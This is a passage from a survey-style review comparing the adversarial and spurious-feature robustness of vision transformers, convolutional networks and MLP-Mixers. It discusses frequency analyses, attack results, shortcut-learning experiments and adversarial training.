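Several experiments avoid the mixing problem by choosing the perturbation independently of the model. Park and Kim added random noise from one narrow frequency band at a time. High-frequency noise hurt a ResNet but had little effect on a ViT, which was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. Since the noise does not depend on the model, the difference must come from the models' sensitivity to it. But random noise is much less damaging than a worst-case perturbation, so the result mainly concerns natural robustness.

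Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested models on filtered clean images, without any adversarial attack. As they removed more of the high frequencies, accuracy fell faster for ResNets than for ViTs. A ResNet-50 with extra training data was more accurate than ViT-L/16 when most frequencies remained, but less accurate when few did. When they removed low frequencies, accuracy fell fastest for the ViTs. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports, from the same kind of low-pass test on ImageNet, that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture.

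The ViTs' preference is relative, though. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the spectrum, that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They found such sets in transformers as well as convolutional networks, mostly corresponding to textures.

Paul and Chen report the result that is hardest to explain by architecture. They added single waves of many frequencies to 1,000 images and recorded the error rate for each wave. The table gives percentiles of these error rates across all the waves.

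| Model | 10th percentile (%) | Median (%) | 95th percentile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.8 | 40.4 | 63.6 |
| BiT-m r101x3 | 13.9 | 16.4 | 24.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 15.1 |

The ViT has the lowest error throughout, but most of its lead over BiT already exists with the least harmful waves. Between the 10th and 95th percentiles, the error rises by 8 points for the ViT, 11 for BiT and 42 for the ResNet-50. BiT, a convolutional network, is almost as insensitive to the choice of frequency as the ViT. Paul and Chen suggest that greater width and pre-training on a larger dataset explain the low sensitivity of both. If so, much of the difference between a ViT and an ordinary ResNet-50 comes from something other than small kernels.

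### Where attacks put their energy

Another approach is to examine the perturbations that an attack finds, since these should exploit the model's weaknesses. Paul and Chen did this with DeepFool, which looks for a very small perturbation. They report that, as they expected, perturbations against ResNet-50 and BiT were concentrated at low frequencies, while those against ViT-B/16 were spread over the whole spectrum. This is almost the reverse of Shao and colleagues' account, in which convolutional networks are weak at high frequencies. It is also hard to reconcile with Paul and Chen's own observation that PGD perturbations looked smoother for the ViT.

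Part of the conflict may come from how people read maps of the spectrum. Suppose each of the 1,024 coefficients in Shao and colleagues' low block carries ten times as much energy as each coefficient outside it. On a map, the energy would look strongly concentrated in the low corner, but that corner would hold only 17% of the total because there are so many more coefficients outside it. DeepFool and PGD also search differently. PGD takes the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth pattern into one with sharp jumps and so adds high frequencies.

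More recently, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) agreed with Shao and colleagues on the direction of the difference. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, they conclude that attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. They made adversarial examples with a perturbation size of eight grey levels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then removed the high frequencies from both the attacked and the clean images and restored them step by step. With only low frequencies present, convolutional networks were nearly as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. As higher frequencies were restored, their accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. For transformers, accuracy on attacked and clean images differed by 10 to 20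 points even when only low frequencies were present.

One of their transformers was Swin-B, which kept only 2.4% accuracy in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test at 0.001, less than any convolutional network. The frequency profile describes where a model is weak, so a model can share the transformers' profile and still be very easy to fool.

The training data also matter. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that 20-step PGD perturbations contain less high-frequency content for an ordinarily trained ImageNet ViT-B/16 than for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model. The ImageNet ViT still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 did.

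### Adding local processing back

The hybrids appear to confirm that local processing in front of a ViT makes it less robust. Adding a ResNet front end to ViT-B/16 raises its clean accuracy by about 8 points, lowers its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 by about 12 points, and shifts its weakness to high frequencies. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added layers memorise edges and lines that recur in the training set, which improves accuracy on clean images but reduces it under attack.

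The gain in clean accuracy is weak evidence for that claim. Paul and Chen list a published accuracy of 84.0% for a plain ViT-B/16 with the same ImageNet-21k pre-training, so a ViT can evidently reach the hybrid's accuracy without a ResNet in front. The two checkpoints that Shao and colleagues compared therefore probably differ in more than the front end.

T2T-ViT-14 allows a closer comparison with DeiT-S/16. Both have 22 million weights and were trained on ImageNet alone, but T2T-ViT-14 merges neighbouring tokens before its main layers. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 is 12.9%, compared with 30.2% for DeiT-S/16, even though its clean accuracy is 2.4 points higher. The larger T2T-ViT-24, which has the same kind of front end and ten more transformer layers, reaches 20.8%. Shao and colleagues credit the higher proportion of transformer layers, but the model also has nearly three times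 as many weights. The T2T results are decent evidence that local processing reduces robustness somewhat under ordinary training, although the training recipes still differ in detail. Convolutional front ends behave differently under adversarial training.

### Averaging is a bias too

The term "weak inductive bias" implies that a ViT ignores fine detail because nothing pushes it towards such detail. Park and Kim instead suggest that attention pushes the network towards smooth patterns, because it averages values with positive weights.

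Suppose two neighbouring patches have values 3 and 1, and each output is a weighted sum with weight 0.7 on the patch itself and 0.3 on its neighbour. The outputs are 2.4 and 1.6. The mean is still 2, but the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.8. A convolution can have negative weights. With weight 2 on the patch itself and −1 on its neighbour, the outputs are 5 and −1, and the difference grows to 6. In signal processing, the first operation is called a low-pass filter and the second a high-pass filter.

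*Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) writes this as a split of the matrix A of attention weights between n tokens:

A = (1/n) 11ᵀ + (A − (1/n) 11ᵀ)

where 1 is a column of ones. The first part replaces every token with the overall mean, and the second carries whatever differences between tokens survive. In the example, the first part gives 2 and 2, and the second adds 0.4 and −0.4. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues that differences between tokens keep fading as a ViT gets deeper. By its analysis, multiple heads, skip connections and the per-token networks only slow this down, since they amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor.

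Measurements suggest that attention tends to reduce high-frequency features, but not always. In Park and Kim's ImageNet ViT, attention layers almost always reduced the high frequencies of the feature map, while the per-token networks increased them. In the early layers, however, attention also increased them. It can do this because two heads with opposite value matrices can subtract one patch from another. Kitessa and Zhao tested how well a linear formula could recover the energy in each of 12 frequency bands of an image from the features of three ViTs (two CLIP models and DINOv2). In every band, recovery was better from the middle layers than from the final output, and worst from the patch map. Information about fine detail therefore does not decrease steadily with depth, although the networks may not use the information that a formula can recover.

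Park and Kim's frequencies are also on a coarser scale than Shao and colleagues', because they describe how features vary from token to token. With 16-pixel patches, the fastest possible variation is an alternation between neighbouring patches, which has a wavelength of 32 pixels and lies well inside Shao and colleagues' low band. Fine texture sits inside the patches and is encoded in the entries of each token, where averaging over tokens does not necessarily affect it. For example, if alternating light and dark columns cover the whole image, every patch looks the same, and averaging identical tokens leaves them unchanged. Attention's low-pass behaviour therefore cannot by itself explain why a ViT resists perturbations a few pixels wide. It would have to work less directly, for example by averaging out textures that differ from patch to patch.

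Park and Kim say there is little support for the usual explanation of transformers' success, which is their weak inductive bias. On CIFAR-100, ViTs with attention limited to a five-by-five neighbourhood of tokens had lower training loss and lower test error than ViTs with global attention. Park and Kim also point out that inserting a simple blur into a convolutional network makes it more accurate and more robust. The blur adds an inductive bias, so if it helps for the same reason as attention, the benefit comes from a bias towards smoothness rather than from weak inductive bias.

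### MLP-Mixer as a control

MLP-Mixer helps separate the effect of weak spatial bias from the effect of averaging. Like a ViT, it has no small kernels, so its spatial bias is weak. But it mixes patches with learned weights that can be negative, so nothing forces it to average them. If weak bias is enough to keep a network from relying on high frequencies, the Mixer should respond to them much as a ViT does. Its response should be closer to a convolutional network's if averaging is responsible.

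The Mixer's sensitivity to frequency looks more like a convolutional network's. At a radius of 0.01, the high-frequency part of the attack leaves the Mixer with 6.7% accuracy, compared with 6.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 33.4% for ViT-B/16. At smaller radii, the Mixer falls between the ViTs and the ResNets. For both the Mixer and ConvNeXt-S, the accuracies that Shao and colleagues list under the unfiltered attack match the AutoAttack results instead of the PGD results, so the filtered figures may not be strictly comparable either. When Benz and colleagues removed frequencies from clean images, the Mixers' accuracy also followed the convolutional trend.

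The Mixer's overall robustness looks more like a ViT's. When Benz and colleagues attacked the models with 20-step PGD at 0.3 grey levels, Mixer-B/16 misclassified 63.4% of images and a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data misclassified 68.3%, compared with 86.3% for ResNet-50. Without an attack, the Mixer and this ViT each misclassified about 14%.

The feature explanation does not easily explain why the Mixer is sensitive to high frequencies yet more robust than ordinary ResNets. Insensitivity to high frequencies therefore cannot be the only way to reach a transformer-like robustness score. The Mixer also has weak spatial bias but not a ViT's frequency profile, so averaging is the more likely source of that profile.

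Mixers are especially vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images. Benz and colleagues made such patterns with a limit of ten grey levels. Patterns made for any of the eight models they tested caused errors on more than 95% of images when added to a Mixer's input. Patterns made for ResNets caused errors on only about 12 to 14% of images for ViT-B/16, which already misclassified 9% without them. Benz and colleagues have no explanation for the Mixers' weakness.

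### One stripe or many

Another assumption built into convolution, unrelated to frequency, could make a network easier to attack. Because the same kernel scans the whole image, a convolutional network tends to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. An attacker can then add evidence for the wrong class in many places at once.

Benz and colleagues illustrated this with a task of two training images, a vertical and a horizontal black stripe, each in the centre of a grey square. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a ViT, each with fewer than five million weights. The perturbations that fooled the convolutional network covered the image with repeated stripes in the other direction. Those that fooled the fully connected network contained a single stripe in the centre, the only place where it had learned to detect one. Those that fooled the ViT consisted of square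 patches.

A simple model shows why repetition helps. Suppose that a network adds up evidence from N separate places, and that planting an amount c in one place takes a perturbation of length c/‖w‖, where w is the kernel. If the attacker plants c/N in each place instead, the combined Euclidean length is

√N · c / (N‖w‖) = c / (√N ‖w‖)

With four places, the attacker needs a perturbation half as long. In the experiment, the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest successful perturbation, needed one of length 12.6 against the convolutional network, 25.1 against the fully connected network and 27.8 against the ViT.

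A second attack gave 17.4, 25.4 and 60.0. The last figure, for the ViT, is more than twice the length that was enough in the first attack, so the second attack clearly searched badly on that network. Benz and colleagues call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability vague, and two images cannot establish it. Zhang's work on downsampling also showed that real convolutional networks are less shift-invariant than this account assumes. But the fully connected network, which has no spatial bias and no attention, did almost as well as the ViT under the first attack. We would expect this if removing a built-in assumption were enough to improve robustness, and the assumption here concerns position, not fine detail.

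### The low-frequency weakness

If transformers rely more on coarse patterns, an attack on coarse patterns should suit them badly. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built one with the Fourier transform, which describes each wave in an image by its magnitude, meaning how strong it is, and its phase, meaning where its peaks fall. Their attack can change the magnitudes, the phases or the pixel values:

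x′ = F⁻¹{ (M · δ_mag) e^(i(φ + δ_phase)) } + δ_pixel

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, M and φ are the magnitudes and phases of the original image, and each δ is a change that the attack optimises. Changing pixel values was the most effective attack on ResNets, while changing phases was the most effective on ViTs and Swin. The phase attack distorted mainly low frequencies in the images used against ViTs and Swin, but mainly high frequencies in those used against ResNet50.

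Kim, Kim and Lee also optimised the phase attack within a single frequency band, which is closer to the test missing from Shao and colleagues' filtering experiment. Changing only the highest band was the least effective option against ViT-B, but against ResNet50 it was even more effective than changing all the phases. A search over all phases includes every solution of the narrower search, so the unrestricted search must have missed good solutions, and the attack strengths are therefore rough. The contrast between the models still agrees with the results of the filtered attack.

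Two further tests concern how much the models depend on phase. When Kim, Kim and Lee combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another, ViT-B chose the class of the phase image in 33.9% of cases and ResNet50 in 2.0%. Phase determines where edges line up, so this suggests that the ViT makes more use of an object's layout. In the other test, ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy when every magnitude was cut by 90%. This result is less informative because the cut just multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, so the test measures tolerance of dark images.

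Mondal and Jagtap summarise the study as showing that convolutional networks stay relatively stable under phase changes while ViTs do not, but the original results are more limited. With strong perturbations, the phase attack succeeded almost every time on every model. With very weak ones, the ViTs were about as robust to it as the ResNets, and all the transformers resisted pixel changes better than the ResNets. The order changes at an image quality of about 45 to 50 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of roughly 1.4 to 0.8 grey levels per pixel. The transformers' extra weakness to phase changes therefore appears only when perturbations are larger than those at which they have an advantage, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

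Training can shift these preferences within one architecture. *HAFI-VLM* (2026) compares the layers of three large ViTs with different pre-training objectives and finds that each distributes energy across frequency bands in its own stable way. Kim, Kim and Lee found that a DeiT-S distilled from a convolutional network was, like the ResNets, more vulnerable to pixel changes than to phase changes, while a DeiT-S without distillation behaved like the other transformers. If the feature explanation is right, becoming more like a convolutional network should have made the distilled model easier to fool, but in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test at 0.001, it kept 43.1% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for the plain DeiT-S.

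## Do vision transformers learn fewer spurious features?

Shao and colleagues' use of the word "spurious" suggests that a ViT is also less likely to mistake a lake for evidence of a water bird. Their filtering experiments can't test this wider claim, but researchers can test it with features that a person could name, such as the lake.

### Spurious and non-robust features

A non-robust feature fails when an attacker makes a small change to the image. A spurious feature fails when circumstances change, for example when a water bird stands on land. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, write an image as

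x = ρ(z_inv, z_e)

where z_inv stands for what makes the object what it is, such as webbed feet, z_e stands for its surroundings, and ρ turns both into pixels. Training data contain a spurious correlation if z_e goes with the label in most images without being part of its meaning.

A lake is spurious evidence for a water bird, but replacing it with a forest changes thousands of pixels by dozens of grey levels. The attacks that ViTs resist better can change each pixel by less than one grey level. Faint feather texture may be genuine evidence that a change of one grey level can erase. A model could therefore ignore backgrounds completely and still be easy to attack, or it could judge by backgrounds alone and be hard to attack, provided it doesn't recognise lakes by faint patterns.

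Bai and colleagues closed their ResNet's gap with the transformer under adversarial attack by adopting parts of the transformer's training recipe, but those changes made little difference on images from outside the training distribution. They credit the transformer's lead on those images to its self-attention-like architecture.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model relies on a spurious feature, because the feature works on most images. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of label y and environment e, and report the lowest result:

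worst-group accuracy = min over (y, e) of the accuracy on group (y, e)

Suppose 950 of 1,000 bird photographs show water birds on water or land birds on land, and the other 50 show the opposite. A model that classifies by background alone is right 95% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

### Water birds on land

Ghosal and colleagues compared ViTs with BiT on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from one set of photographs and pasted onto water or land backgrounds from another. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. They also trained models to recognise grey hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Men made up 80% of the grey-haired people in the training images, so gender was the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy by pre-training dataset.

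| Pre-training | Model | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT, 211 million weights | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT, 24 million weights | 75.1 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-B/16 | 44.6 | 88.0 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S/16 | 46.7 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet | BiT, 211 million weights | 60.3 | 88.3 |
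| ImageNet | BiT, 24 million weights | 63.5 | 90.9 |

After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the two ViTs in the table beat both BiTs, but a tiny ViT, with 71.7% on Waterbirds, did not. After pre-training on ImageNet alone, the order reverses, and the DeiTs score below 50% on their worst group, which is worse than guessing. DeiT-B and ViT-B have the same design, but their Waterbirds scores differ by 45 points, five times the gap between ViT-B and the best BiT.

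The pre-training datasets differ in their labels as well as their size. ImageNet-21k has far more classes, including more kinds of birds, so its finer labels may help as much as the extra images. DeiT and ViT also use different data augmentation.

Fine-tuning also favoured the transformers. Ghosal and colleagues gave ViT-B 2,000 training steps and BiT 500, or about 214 and 53 passes through Waterbirds. In their separate test of ViT-S, accuracy on the rare combinations kept rising until about the 50th pass, although average accuracy levelled off at about the 30th. BiT had learned every training image by the end, including all the water birds on land, so it was not simply undertrained, but the schedule may still account for part of the nine-point gap.

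When Ghosal and colleagues removed some of the 56 water birds on land from the training set, both ViT and BiT got worse, but BiT declined faster and was close to guessing once 90% of those images were gone. A ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k seems to learn more than BiT from a few counterexamples, which may help explain why the pre-trained ViTs did well.

The other experiment tested the role of global attention by allowing each patch to attend only to patches within a certain distance. Worst-group accuracy fell steadily as that distance shrank, and at a distance of two, the model got every image in the smallest group wrong. The researchers concluded that global attention protects against spurious features. But they restricted attention only at test time, in a model that had learned to use global attention, and disabling part of any trained network is likely to reduce accuracy on the hardest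 images first. A fairer test would be to train a second model with local attention from the start.

### Swapped backgrounds

ImageNet-9 measures how much existing models rely on backgrounds, without fine-tuning them on a biased dataset. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap is the drop in accuracy when the background comes from a random class instead of the same class.

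Paul and Chen (2021) reported that ViT was more robust to background changes than BiT on ImageNet-9. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) repeated the test with more models in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*.

| Model | Year of test | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 2021 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 6.8 |
| BiT-m r101x3 | 2021 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 4.6 |
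| ResNet-50 | 2021 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 2022 | 94.1 | 90.1 | 4.0 |
| BiT-m r101x3 | 2022 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 4.5 |
| Swin-L | 2022 | 93.0 | 88.5 | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2022 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2022 | 95.2 | 92.3 | 2.9 |

In Paul and Chen's results, misleading backgrounds lower accuracy by 6.8 points for ViT and 4.6 for BiT, which contradicts their claim if we judge by the size of the drop. The claim holds only for total accuracy, which is higher for ViT on every version of the images. ViT's lead may be partly due to how Paul and Chen prepared the images, because Pinto and colleagues found that BiT is unusually sensitive to resizing and cropping. One large BiT scored 78.2% on ordinary ImageNet images with the standard procedure and 84.5% with the one recommended for BiT. The two studies' BiT results on ImageNet-9 are almost identical, so both probably used the standard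 procedure.

ViT-L/16 has a gap of 6.8 points in one study, which puts it behind BiT, and 4.0 in the other, which puts it ahead. Pinto and colleagues probably used later weights for the same design. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, has the smallest gaps in either study.

ImageNet-9 also has a separate challenge score. ResNet-50, which had the largest background gap in 2021, scored highest at 22.3%, followed by ViT-L/16 at 20.0% and BiT at 3.8%. Paul and Chen were surprised that ViT did worse than ResNet-50 and suspected that cutting images into patches loses local structure.

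### The easier half of the picture

Pinto and colleagues also tested what a model learns when two features predict the label equally well. They joined handwritten digits to small photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck, and fine-tuned each model to tell the pairs apart. At test time, they randomized either the digit or the photograph.

With a random digit, the accuracy of every model except ViT-L/16 fell to between 48% and 49%, no better than guessing. The same models stayed above 99.6% with a random photograph, so BiT, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT-B/16 had all learned the digit and ignored the vehicle. ViT-L/16 differed slightly, scoring 52.8% with a random digit and 95.7% with a random photograph.

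The two halves of each image define the label equally, so the models made no mistake by using the digit. But the experiment shows that global attention doesn't make a network especially likely to use all the features in an image. If a spurious feature is the simplest one available, a ViT is about as likely to rely on it as a convolutional network.

### Shape and texture

Many researchers have compared the two architectures by testing whether they recognise objects by shape or by texture. The usual benchmark uses images such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and measures how often a model classifies them by shape ("cat") or by texture ("elephant"). In Pinto and colleagues' tests of 13 models, ViT-L/16 resisted the misleading texture best, with 47.2% accuracy. ViT-B/16 (30.8%) and ConvNeXt-B (30.6%) scored about the same, and Swin-B scored lowest at 27.0%.

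The cue-conflict benchmark is doubtful. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that its usual score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Texture is also not always spurious, since it is the best evidence that an image shows a honeycomb.

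Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. When they cut images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys local shape, an older ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and ViT kept 64%. When they smoothed away texture instead, the older ResNet-50 kept 80%, the modern one 87%, and ViT 92%. Most of the gap between the older ResNet-50 and ViT in the shuffling test therefore comes from training, not architecture. Some modern augmentations resemble the shuffling, as Burgert and colleagues note, so the recipe may have prepared the networks for this particular test.

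### Planted shortcuts

Natural datasets contain many correlations, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has learned. A cleaner method is to add a shortcut, an artificial cue that reveals the label, and then remove it.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added the same white square, four by four pixels, to every training image, at a position that revealed the label. They trained convolutional networks, ViTs and multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) on four sets of small images (two of digits, one of clothing and CIFAR-10). Each network scored almost perfectly on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. On all four datasets, the drop was largest for the ViTs, smaller for the perceptrons and smallest for the convolutional networks.

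A plausible reason is that position codes make "white square in patch five" easy for a ViT to represent, whereas a convolutional layer responds to the square the same way wherever it is. A convolutional network can still work out the position, from the edges of the image or in its final layers, but doing so takes more learning. Weight sharing, which may have hurt the convolutional network in the stripe experiment, is an advantage here.

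The size of the effect is less certain, because Suhail and Sethi measured reliance as the difference between the two test scores. A network that would reach only 70% on CIFAR-10 if trained without white squares will lose about 30 points when the square is removed, even if it has learned everything else it could. ViTs generally learn poorly from small datasets, so some of their larger drop may reflect weak object recognition rather than greater reliance on the shortcut. A network trained on unmarked images would have provided a baseline.

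A different shortcut gives a different ranking. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used texture as the cue and varied how often it matched the label. They call this probability p the cue's precision. With K classes, the texture carries

I = log₂K + p log₂p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (K − 1))

bits of information about the label. For ten classes, this is zero at p = 0.1, where the match is pure chance, about 1.7 bits at p = 0.75 and 3.3 bits at p = 1, where the texture gives the answer away. They then tested the networks on conflict images, where the texture belongs to the wrong class.

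In a task with four shapes and four textures, where texture was highly predictive, a small convolutional network and a small ViT both mostly named the texture on conflict images, in which shape and texture disagreed. The convolutional network classified 5.6% of these images by shape, and the ViT 3.8%. In a second task with textured digits, the attention-based network did much better than the convolutional one. When the texture had matched the label a quarter of the time in early training, the attention-based network scored 95.4% on conflict images and the convolutional network scored 63.3%. When the texture had always matched, they scored 48.0% and 3.2%.

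Together with the white-square results, these results suggest that an architecture affects which shortcuts are easy to learn. The ViTs were worse with a cue defined by position. The attention-based network was better with one of the two texture cues, and small kernels detect texture well. The networks in both studies were tiny, so this is only a hypothesis about large models.

Park and colleagues warn against using their results to rank architectures, because precision mattered more consistently than design. They overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs, computed features with several fixed encoders (networks that turn images into features), including ResNets, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, and trained a simple classifier on those features. Average accuracy on conflict images was 56.9% at p = 0.1, 44.9% at p = 0.75 and 11.4% at p = 1. Most of the drop came when the last counterexamples were removed,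 much as BiT's accuracy fell sharply on Waterbirds once few water birds on land were left.

The effect can be as large within one ViT as between any two architectures. With features from ViT-B/16, the classifier was 72.5% accurate on conflict images at p = 0.5. When Park and colleagues degraded the training images but made the texture always match, that accuracy fell to 3.7%. Accuracy on images with matching textures was 89% in both cases, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

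Early protection against spurious features does not last, at least in convolutional networks. Park and colleagues trained a small network and a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with an uninformative texture, which gave 30.5% accuracy on conflict images. Accuracy fell to 4.7% after one pass through images with a highly predictive texture. They did not run this experiment on a ViT.

### Traces of the camera

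Some spurious features are nearly invisible, and these most resemble the fine patterns in Shao and colleagues' argument. Cameras, file compression and resizing leave slight marks on the pixels. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 47 image encoders pick up these marks. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier to predict the camera or the processing from its features.

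Features from encoders trained to match images with captions contained the most information about how a photograph was processed and which camera took it. In the best cases, a classifier using these features could identify which of six JPEG compression levels an image had with more than 80% accuracy. To test for the camera's maker, Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph so that the classifier could not infer the maker from the subject. Accuracy still exceeded 20% for every caption-trained encoder and 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine makers. Features from supervised ConvNeXts also contained a lot of information about processing, and those from self-supervised models generally contained the least.

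These traces affect which images the encoders treat as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each encoder to search for the matching picture from the other device. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

Being a ViT neither causes nor prevents the problem. Ramos and colleagues compared six encoders by counting how many of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of device. CLIP's ViT-L/14 had the highest share, 70.0%, and a supervised ViT-H/14 had the lowest, 53.1%. A supervised ConvNeXt-B, which is a convolutional network, had 57.1%.

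In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause. They suspected that the traces are useful in training because they correlate with what the image shows. Football photographs, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, recompressed a chosen share of its images with that setting, and recompressed the rest with random settings. They trained a ResNet-50, a ViT-S/16 and a ViT-B/16 on these images.

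All three models became more sensitive to JPEG traces as the correlation between JPEG settings and labels grew. With no correlation, a classifier could barely predict the JPEG setting from the ResNet's features. With a strong correlation, the ResNet also became more sensitive to resizing and to the camera's maker, even though neither was tied to the labels. It had apparently become sensitive to faint pixel-level signals in general. Similar experiments with captioned photographs gave consistent results for a ResNet-50, a ViT-S/16 and a ConvNeXt-T.

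Augmentation can remove much of this sensitivity. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with added blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey, the effect of camera type on image search fell from 3.5 points to 1.6, while ImageNet accuracy dropped only from 78.2% to 77.3%. DINOv2, a self-supervised ViT that is among the least sensitive encoders, uses the same kinds of augmentation, so its low sensitivity may have little to do with its architecture.

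Pre-training on more data can make a ViT less dependent on backgrounds, as it did on Waterbirds, but more dependent on JPEG compression traces. Stojnić and colleagues found that ConvNeXts, Swins and ViTs were all more sensitive to these traces when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet, and that JPEG settings correlate more strongly with the labels in the larger set.

### Do weaker assumptions leave more shortcuts?

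Shao and colleagues expect a weaker inductive bias to keep out unwanted features, but the opposite argument is equally natural. A network with fewer assumptions to limit what it learns can use more genuine patterns, but also more accidental ones, such as a link between two distant corners of an image. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) state in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* that ViTs have made shortcut learning worse for this reason.

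Their experiment includes no convolutional networks, so it does not test that statement. They removed each of a ViT's 196 patch tokens in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above one means the surroundings mattered more than the object. ViTs with the same design but different training relied on the surroundings to very different degrees, which is hard to explain if architecture determines that reliance.

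The amount and variety of training data could reconcile the two arguments. If the data contain few counterexamples to accidental patterns, a flexible network can learn many of them. With richer data, training rules out most of these patterns, and the flexibility becomes an advantage. This would explain why the ViTs in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment did worse than BiT after pre-training on ImageNet but better after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

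This explanation is incomplete. A multilayer perceptron makes even fewer assumptions about images than a ViT, yet it relied less on the white squares. More data also cannot rule out a pattern that holds throughout the data, such as the JPEG traces. Whether a network learns a particular shortcut depends on how easily it can represent the shortcut and whether the training images contradict it, and the strength of the inductive bias alone predicts neither.

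The evidence therefore suggests that ViTs with large-scale pre-training can make better use of rare counterexamples, but not that ViTs in general learn fewer spurious features. Avoiding spurious features also does not go together with resisting attacks. ConvNeXt had the smallest background gaps but was almost as easy to fool as an ordinary ResNet under AutoAttack. DeiT-S resisted that attack better than any convolutional network in Shao and colleagues' test, although its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was below chance.

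## Which architecture is more robust after adversarial training?

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks, whereas any robustness from ordinary training is a by-product. It lets both transformers and convolutional networks keep useful accuracy against perturbations of four grey levels, where ordinarily trained models score zero or close to it. This makes adversarial training a harder test of the two explanations. If a smoother loss or a weaker inductive bias gave transformers a lasting advantage, that advantage should remain after both are adversarially trained.

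### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; w) ]

For each batch of images, PGD or a similar attack looks for the change to each image that most increases the current network's loss. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so most ImageNet studies use only one to three steps. With two steps, training for 300 epochs takes 900 of these passes per image, compared with 300 in standard training.

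Adversarial training, through its inner maximisation, pushes any architecture towards a loss that stays low throughout the perturbation radius, and away from features that a small perturbation can reverse. A tie after adversarial training would show that the transformers' advantage disappears once training supplies the properties their architecture was supposed to provide, not that they lack an advantage after ordinary training. A convolutional lead would be harder to explain, because neither smoother loss surfaces nor weaker inductive bias gives a reason to expect one.

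Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with GELU were equally robust after adversarial training. Later studies changed the training and the model designs and no longer found equal robustness.

### Getting a transformer to train

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, looked for an adversarial training recipe that suits transformers, working mainly with CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and perturbations of up to eight grey levels. When trained from random weights, ViT-B failed to fit even the training set, withstanding attacks on only about 30% of its images. Starting from weights produced by standard pretraining on ImageNet or ImageNet-21k raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 percentage points on average. ImageNet-21k, though larger, worked no better than ImageNet.

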